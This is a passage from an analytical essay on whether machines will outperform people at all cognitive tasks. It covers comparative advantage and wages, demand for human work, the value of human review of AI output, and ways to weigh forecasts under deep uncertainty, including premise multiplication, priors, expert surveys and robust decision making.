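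The machine is better at both research and advice, but the person should advise because they give up less research for each unit of advice. If clients need 10 units of advice, a machine working alone provides them in 12 minutes and produces 80 units of research in the rest of the hour. If the person provides 2 of those units, the machine has time to produce 84 units of research. If the person does research instead, the two together produce 81.

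In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind (2025) illustrates this by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spends knitting is an hour he can't spend playing football. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything.

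The example doesn't show whether the knitters can live on their wages. In the table, an hour of the person's advice is worth 2/50, or 0.04, of a machine-hour. If a machine-hour costs $10, nobody will pay more than 40 cents for an hour of that advice. The person can earn $20 an hour only if a machine-hour costs at least $500. The advice also has to be checked, and if checking an hour of it takes more than 2.4 minutes of machine time, employing the person is a loss even at a wage of zero.

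Messi's time stays scarce because there is only one of him, but owners of machines can copy software and buy more chips. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while machine time remains expensive, perhaps because chips or electricity are scarce. Susskind acknowledges this weakness, and in some of his models wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Other economists have models in which people do well, but that result depends heavily on the economy continuing to create new tasks at which people have the comparative advantage.

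### Work that people want from people

Some work is valuable partly because a person does it. Chess is more popular than ever although programs play it far better than people, and Susskind thinks this is because audiences care about human achievement as well as good moves. For similar reasons, he expects demand for hand-made furniture and for paintings by people. Comfort may be a stronger example, because a dying patient may want someone who feels their suffering too, not just a program that can recognise it.

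How much work this preference could support depends on the activity. Chess needs few players because one game can entertain millions of viewers, while a dying patient needs somebody's full attention. Preferences can also change. Susskind doubts that people would always insist on a human doctor, however much better machines became at diagnosis, and suggests that listeners might even come to prefer music made by machines.

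Some people think that humans should do certain work, such as sentencing criminals, whatever the quality of the result. Susskind argues that this view can survive any improvement in machines only if results don't count at all. For example, someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions better would have to change her mind if machines gave clearer explanations.

In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor (2024) rejects measuring human intelligence by completed tasks. She points out that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", leaves out anything that no market pays for. A parent playing with a child is behaving intelligently but isn't looking for the most efficient solution to a problem. Vallor would not call a machine superhuman for solving problems faster than people, any more than we call a cheetah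 superhuman for running faster.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word and not to treat dominance as a measure of people's worth. But it does not show that people would do the tasks better. The claim does not cover playing with a child to the extent that the parent is not trying to produce a result. Vallor also notes that cooking gained status after microwave ovens became common, and that people still run outdoors although treadmills are more convenient. People enjoy both activities for their own sake, but few feel that way about filing their taxes, which Vallor would happily leave to AI.

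In *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, Aaronson accepts that machines will beat people at every goal for which anyone can measure performance. He says inventing new games and genres will be left to people, who can call them better because they haven't told the machines the standards in advance. He also says each reader will always beat the machines at calculating what that reader would do, because a program might be right 95 per cent of the time but the reader will be right every time.

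When a commenter questioned the 100 per cent, Aaronson explained that people may make the prediction by taking the action. That guarantees they win, but it counts an action as a forecast. A woman who has to write down on Monday what she will order for lunch on Friday could be wrong, and a program that knew her habits might do better. Even if Aaronson is right, each person wins at only one task, and the claim is about virtually all tasks.

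### Human groups and human bodies

A February 2026 article in The Conversation argues that comparing AI with individual people is a category error. Scientists rely on shared language, methods and institutions, and diverse groups that communicate well can outperform their best members. The article adds that people learn through touch, movement and emotion from infancy, while language models learn patterns from text. It concludes that machines won't surpass human intelligence unless they can take part in this collective, embodied and ethical life, and that there is no evidence they can.

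The point about individuals is right, and the standard for dominance already allows for it by comparing machines with large groups of experts. But the article also compares human groups with machines that work alone. Its claim that AI systems do not cooperate is hard to reconcile with the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem later that year. Those agents divided up a difficult problem and combined the results, even if they formed no social bonds. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI systems as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

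Diversity could still give human groups an advantage. Suppose 101 advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Copies of one model may be close to the second case. Developers can reduce the problem by training models on different data, but The Conversation reports that about 80 per cent of online content is in just ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Knowledge that nobody has written down is even harder for such models to acquire. Present systems do have these weaknesses, but developers could reduce them by recording more speech and letting machines learn from their own experience.

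Some skills, such as judging whether a chair will be comfortable, might have to be learned through a body. If so, language models would do those tasks badly, and people would keep an advantage at them until somebody built machines with suitable senses. But although people learn to reason through their bodies, there may be other ways to learn. AI systems that did not grow up in a human society have already out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations, so some social skills evidently do not require a human childhood.

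### People with the best machines

A person who uses the best machine should never do worse than the machine, because she can always copy its answer. The standard for dominance avoids this problem by not letting the experts use advanced AI. But anyone deciding whether to hire a person needs to know whether she adds anything to what the machine can do alone.

People can make mistakes even when they only copy a machine's choices. Gwern Branwen pointed out in the comments under Aaronson's poem that chess players working with programs have lost games by clicking on the wrong square. Another commenter replied that good players can still help when two programs disagree, because they know which kinds of position each program misjudges. That advantage in chess seems to have faded as the programs improved.

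A little algebra shows why this could happen in other fields. Suppose a machine is right with probability m. A person reviews its answers, corrects a fraction c of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction w of the right ones. Together they are right with probability

m(1 − w) + (1 − m)c.

This is higher than m only if w is less than c(1 − m)/m. If she catches half of the machine's mistakes and the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, she can spoil up to 5.6 per cent of its correct answers and still be useful. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she can spoil only about 0.5 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent only about 0.05 per cent. As the machine improves, a reviewer who does not improve will eventually do more harm than good.

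Human review also takes time. At one answer a second, a machine produces 28,800 in an eight-hour day, while a person who spends a minute on each can review 480. The review can be worth the delay if a mistake would be very expensive or if the law requires somebody to take responsibility.

Military decisions are an example of both. According to VOA, the US Treasury Secretary said in November that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machines' recommendations. An officer would then still sign the order, but mostly on the basis of a machine's analysis.

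## How to weigh the arguments under deep uncertainty

People who know all the existing arguments can still disagree about whether machines will outperform us, because there are no records of similar cases from which to calculate the odds. They can instead estimate the odds by multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises, counting the years in which researchers have failed, or asking experts. The answer can range from 5 to 80 per cent, depending on the method and the starting assumptions.

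### What makes uncertainty deep

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker faces risk when she doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, so she can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory faces uncertainty, because no earlier decision is similar enough for him to estimate the odds that way.

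Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, developed the idea of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call uncertainty deep when the people involved in a decision don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes the situation, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes.

Whether machines will outperform people at all cognitive tasks is deeply uncertain because people disagree about both how to model the question and what probabilities to assign. Some treat it as a question about physics, some as a growth curve and others as a search that might fail. Even people who share a model disagree about the numbers, and we have no record of other civilisations developing computers from which to estimate how often machines overtake their makers. Disagreement about values affects what we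 should do about the claim, but not whether it is true.

### Multiplying the premises

The most direct method is to give each premise a probability and multiply them. For simplicity, we can combine room for better hardware and room for better results into one premise, which leaves four. The probabilities in this table are illustrations, not measured estimates.

| Premise | Optimist | Sceptic | Sceptic's total if she adopts the optimist's figure |
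|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can do whatever a brain does | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Much better performance than ours is possible | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| People can find a design that works | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| People will build the machines and give them the work | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| **All four** | **0.73** | **0.25** | |

The sceptic thinks each premise is at least as likely to be true as false, yet she gives the conclusion only a 25 per cent chance. She and the optimist disagree mostly about finding a design. If he persuaded her completely about computation, her estimate would rise only to 27 per cent, so the much-discussed arguments about Gödel's theorem and microtubules hardly affect their disagreement.

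Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In symbols, if A, B, C and D are the premises,

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

If someone judges each premise separately instead, the chance that all four are true depends on how the premises are connected. It can't be higher than the smallest of the four figures or lower than their sum minus three, which is the result if no two premises ever fail together. That gives a range of 70 to 85 per cent for the optimist's figures and 0 to 50 per cent for the sceptic's. The premises probably tend to be true together. For example, if minds much better than ours are possible, there are likely to be more working designs to find. Multiplying the separate judgements would then give too low a figure.

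Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that multiplying the probabilities of many stages usually gives too low a result, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each gives about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the fourth should go up, and people tend not to raise them enough. They also overlook ways around a stage and hesitate to give any probability close to 1. Someone who never goes above 95 per cent for a single stage can give an argument with four premises at most 81 per cent. They can give AI Impacts' ten steps, treated as separate stages, at most 60 per cent, though the two versions make much the same case.

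One bad forecast doesn't show that multiplying usually fails, and people also make the opposite mistake. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts, although it can't be. Writing out the premises guards against this. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false, but that possibility adds little here. Engineers might build machines that use an uncomputable process, but the sceptic gives only a 10 per cent chance that the brain uses one, so this could add at most 10 percentage points to her total.

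### Counting the years without success

Another method is to set the premises aside and use only the historical record. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and 70 years later nobody has built a machine that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent probability that this will never happen and an 80 per cent probability that it is possible, with the same unknown chance of success each year. If it is possible in this sense and people keep trying, even a tiny yearly chance makes success certain in the end.

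Seventy failures count heavily against "possible" only if she expected the yearly chance to be large. In a standard model, the chance of success is 1/N in the first year and 1/(N + n) after n failures, because each failure suggests that success is harder than it seemed. The probability of failing 70 times in a row is then

(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + 68)/(N + 69) = (N − 1)/(N + 69),

because everything else cancels.

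If she initially considers every yearly chance from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, N is 2 and the probability of 70 failures is 1/71. "Never" predicts the failures with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the probability left for "possible" is

(0.8 × 1/71) / (0.8 × 1/71 + 0.2) ≈ 0.05.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, used a more careful version of this method. His priors are semi-informative because they draw on facts such as how often other ambitious research projects succeed, but not on how close present AI systems are to the goal. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 fits this approach. The probability of 70 failures is then 299/369, or about 0.81, and the result is

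(0.8 × 0.81) / (0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2) ≈ 0.76.

The same 70 years therefore support either 5 or 76 per cent. The lower figure is easy to reject, because a uniform prior implies a 50 per cent chance, as of 1956, of success within a year and a 67 per cent chance within two. The higher figure mostly reflects the 80 per cent she started with. Failures can only lower that number, and any first-year chance below 1 in 300 leaves it between 76 and 80. If she had started with a 50 per cent chance of "never", the same calculation would have given 45 per cent.

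The method also gives a year of research in 2026 the same weight as one in 1957. Assuming success is possible and the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the chance of success would take another 369 years to reach 50 per cent, and no proof or tournament result could change that. Davidson partly addressed this by also running versions that count researcher-years and computing power instead of calendar years. His central estimate was about an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, and he thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1 to 18 per cent.

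Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes that report's model as a series of trials that each succeed or fail, like coin tosses. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. That seems too harsh, because the calculation does show that 70 years of failure is weak evidence against a goal that nobody should have expected to reach quickly, although it can't show whether the goal is reachable.

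### Asking experts

Experts can consider what both calculations leave out, though they may do it badly. Their survey answers also depend a great deal on the questions.

| Survey | What the machines would have to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, different wording | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent chance by 2098 |
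| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | Outperform strong professionals at 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80 per cent chance before 2100 |

The first two rows come from AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, describes the method. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

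The 56-year gap between the two dates is odd. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Rewording a question doesn't always change the answers this much. In 2023, four versions of a question about human extinction or something similar all got median answers of 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. Researchers may not have settled views about dates this far ahead. Their estimate of when machines could do every task has also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one.

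A forecast date is only indirect evidence about a claim without a deadline. The share of experts who answer "never" would be more useful. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 50 of 123 people at a Dartmouth conference in 2006 said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the paper's own survey of 170 people in 2012 and 2013, 16.5 per cent answered "never" when asked for the year by which a machine would be 90 per cent likely to do most professions as well as a typical person. That answer means only that they thought the likelihood would never reach 90 per cent. Only 4.1 per cent answered "never" for a 50 per cent chance.

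Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 3.9 per cent said nobody can build AGI and 22.3 per cent said it already exists. These polls asked different people different questions, so they don't measure a trend, but outright denial seems to have become rare among researchers. Accepting that AGI is possible is still a weaker position than accepting dominance. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within 30 years of reaching the human level. The median answer was 75 per cent overall, but only 50 per cent among the most cited AI authors.

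The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader. Its *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, as well as 58 superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

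This standard is below dominance, which requires machines to beat groups of experts. The question is also about what panellists will agree on, not about AGI itself. The institute once blurred that difference by reporting a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had instead predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say the world looked most like the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* explains.

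Such panels have a poor track record on AI, and they have mostly underestimated progress. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on three AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results probabilities of only 21, 25 and 44 per cent, and superforecasters had given them 9, 7 and 20 per cent. In May 2026 one AI system reached a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80 per cent success, while the panel's median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

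Mathematics provides a longer-range test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave 81 per cent and the least optimistic quarter 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Only a year later, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to pay the prize, because its president says the rules date from a "pre-AI era" (*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, International Business Times Australia, 2026), but the forecast doesn't depend on the prize. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 81 per cent gets 0.04 and a forecast of 30 per cent gets 0.49.

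This record is a reason to think that experts' dates are too late. It is weaker evidence about their 80 per cent estimate, because someone can underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right that machines will never outperform people at the last few tasks.

### Who has to prove what

People who distrust all these numbers often argue about the burden of proof instead. The philosopher Dan Williams describes what he calls default scepticism, which starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he applies it to the view that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world within years. That would be the largest and fastest change in human history, so on this principle we should think it unlikely before looking at the details.

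Bayes' rule makes the principle precise. If a claim starts with a probability of 1 per cent, the odds against it are 99 to 1, and reaching even odds takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The argument is then about where the claim should start. A low starting probability is reasonable for a transformation within five years, because most five-year periods don't contain one. It is harder to justify for a claim about the whole future of technology. "Machines will do virtually everything better" and "machines will always fall short at a large share of tasks" are both sweeping statements about an unlimited period, and it isn't obvious which is the extraordinary one, so both need evidence.

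Optimists often point out that nobody knows of any barrier. How strongly that supports their view depends on how likely researchers were to find a barrier if there were one. Suppose we start with a 30 per cent chance that a barrier exists. If researchers would have found it by now with 90 per cent probability, their failure to find one lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. If they would have found it with only 10 per cent probability, the chance is still about 28 per cent.

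Physicists have searched extensively for departures from known laws at the temperature of the brain, so the absence of a known barrier strongly supports the premise about computation. It gives much weaker support to the premise that people can find a design, because an obstacle to finding one might appear only after researchers had tried everything else, and they have worked with large amounts of computing power for little more than a decade.

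Williams prefers what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving quickly, doesn't predict that progress will soon stall, and doesn't suppose that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never reproduce. But she expects slower self-improvement, less powerful and more uneven superintelligence, and more gradual effects on society than enthusiasts do.

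Williams is broadly sympathetic to this position, but he thinks its defenders must accept that none of their arguments is conclusive. They therefore have to allow that the enthusiasts could be right, and this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also thinks they must accept that their best arguments concern speed and scale, not direction. He adds that enthusiasts have the better forecasting record. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. A scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 has held up well. One successful scenario is weak evidence, though, because many people wrote scenarios and we remember the accurate ones.

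A sceptic who accepts that machines are heading towards superintelligence has conceded much of the long-run claim, because slow progress is enough if it never stops. The sceptic can still argue that if superintelligence stayed uneven forever, machines might be far ahead at most tasks but behind at a large minority, and so would not outperform people at all of them. But this argument requires a reason why the gaps would be permanent, which is much harder to find than a reason why progress will be slow.

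### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the chance of an accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the asteroid's orbit. Human extinction from AI has no past cases and no reliable theory, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements expressed as numbers. Governments also owe a justification to the people whose freedom they restrict, and a guess that those people have no reason to accept is a poor justification.

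They add that nobody can check how well forecasters estimate very small risks. A forecaster who says 2 per cent for each of many events whose true probability is 1 per cent is wrong by a factor of two, but it would take about 1,600 independent questions to show clearly that her worse Brier score was not due to chance.

That part of their argument does not apply well to dominance, where the disputed figures are far from zero. If events like this one happened 73 per cent of the time, about 14 of them would be enough to show that the optimist was a better forecaster than the sceptic. But there is only one such event, and it may be centuries away.

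The rest of their argument does apply, and some researchers agree with it in practice. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 per cent, while others considered it low. Some said that too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

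The usual reply is that nobody can avoid relying on a probability. A government that does nothing because the numbers are unreliable acts as though the chance were small, with no better evidence for that. Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. If the optimist and the sceptic had only called dominance "quite possible", they would not have noticed that they disagree mainly about design. These are good reasons to use numbers in an argument, but they don't show that a single number is reliable enough to justify a law.

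Genewein and colleagues raise a related problem with averages. When something grows exponentially, small differences in the growth rate soon produce enormous differences in the outcome, so a mean or median forecast may not help decision-makers much. For example, if METR's time horizon doubles every four months for ten years, it ends up about 7,400 times longer than if it doubles every seven. A plan based on the middle of that range would probably assume a time horizon that is far too long or far too short.

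### Choosing without agreeing on a number

One alternative is to use a range instead of a single probability. The statistician Peter Walley set out a theory of such imprecise probabilities in a 1991 book. A person who finds both the optimist and the sceptic reasonable could say that her probability is between 25 and 73 per cent, without choosing a point in between. This is a more honest statement of what she knows, but she can't always use it to decide what to do, because one choice may be best at 25 per cent and another at 73.

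Sometimes, however, the same choice is best across the whole range. Many governments get much of their income by taxing wages, which would shrink if machines took over most cognitive work. The scores in this table are invented, and 100 is the best result.

| Choice | Score if machines come to dominate | Score if they never do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep taxing wages | 0 | 100 |
| Tax the machines' owners instead, starting now | 90 | 40 |
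| Prepare the new tax, but wait | 75 | 90 |

At a probability of 25 per cent, preparing has an expected score of 86, against 75 for keeping the wage tax and 53 for switching now. At 73 per cent, preparing scores 79, keeping the wage tax 27 and switching now 77. Preparing is the best choice at any probability between 12 and 77 per cent, so the optimist and the sceptic could both vote for it while still disagreeing about the probability.

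Lempert and his colleagues build their method, robust decision making, on this idea. They test each option in many possible futures, look for those in which it fails badly, and then try to improve it. They prefer an option that does reasonably well in most futures to one that is ideal in a single forecast. A simple version compares the most each choice could lose relative to the best alternative. Here the largest loss is 90 points for keeping the wage tax, 60 for switching now and 15 for preparing.

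Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make sense whichever forecast is right, so on this point they are close to people who take the probabilities more seriously. But someone still has to choose which futures to include and how to score them. If a planner includes every imaginable future, hardly any policy will look safe. If the range ran from 5 to 95 per cent, each of the three taxes would be best somewhere within it. Waiting can also be a mistake if change comes faster than a parliament can act. And a robust policy lets a planner act without settling whether machines will outperform us.

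### What should change people's minds

People should change their forecasts only as much as new evidence surprises them. After METR reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, many people shortened their forecasts, but Zvi Mowshowitz changed his very little because he had already expected it. He argued that anyone who changed theirs a lot had probably misjudged the earlier evidence. By the same reasoning, another AI proof of a famous theorem should now hardly change anyone's forecast, because most sceptics already accept that machines can do this and have doubts about other tasks.

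Sceptics should become less doubtful if machines begin to succeed at tasks where results take a long time to score or where they have to learn on the job. It would be strong evidence if an AI system joined a company knowing nothing about it and, after a year, did better than a good human recruit. A trial with rules fixed in advance would also be strong evidence if the drugs that AI systems chose to test worked more often than those chosen by experienced teams.

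Evidence that AI is improving AI research should also count, because it bears directly on whether people can find a design. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and saw no significant bottleneck ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations. A similar result at another company, with the evidence published, would be more persuasive.

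Optimists should become less confident if effective computing power grew another thousandfold and machines still made no progress on some large group of tasks, especially if several very different methods stalled at the same point. They should also become less confident if machines stayed level with the best human forecasting teams for ten years despite much more computing power, because that would suggest a ceiling near human performance. A ban on superintelligence that held for decades while computers became cheaper would count against the premise that people will build the machines. The most dramatic evidence would be a repeatable experiment in which neurons did something that known physics can't explain and no computer could imitate.

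Shared evidence brings people's estimates together only slowly. Suppose AI systems learn new jobs well, and this is four times as likely if people can find a design as it is if they can't. The sceptic's probability that people can find a design rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and her overall probability rises from 25 to 40. The optimist's overall probability also rises, from 73 to 79, so the gap between them narrows only from 48 points to just under 40. They would need several more pieces of evidence that strong to roughly agree about design, and they would still disagree about the other premises.
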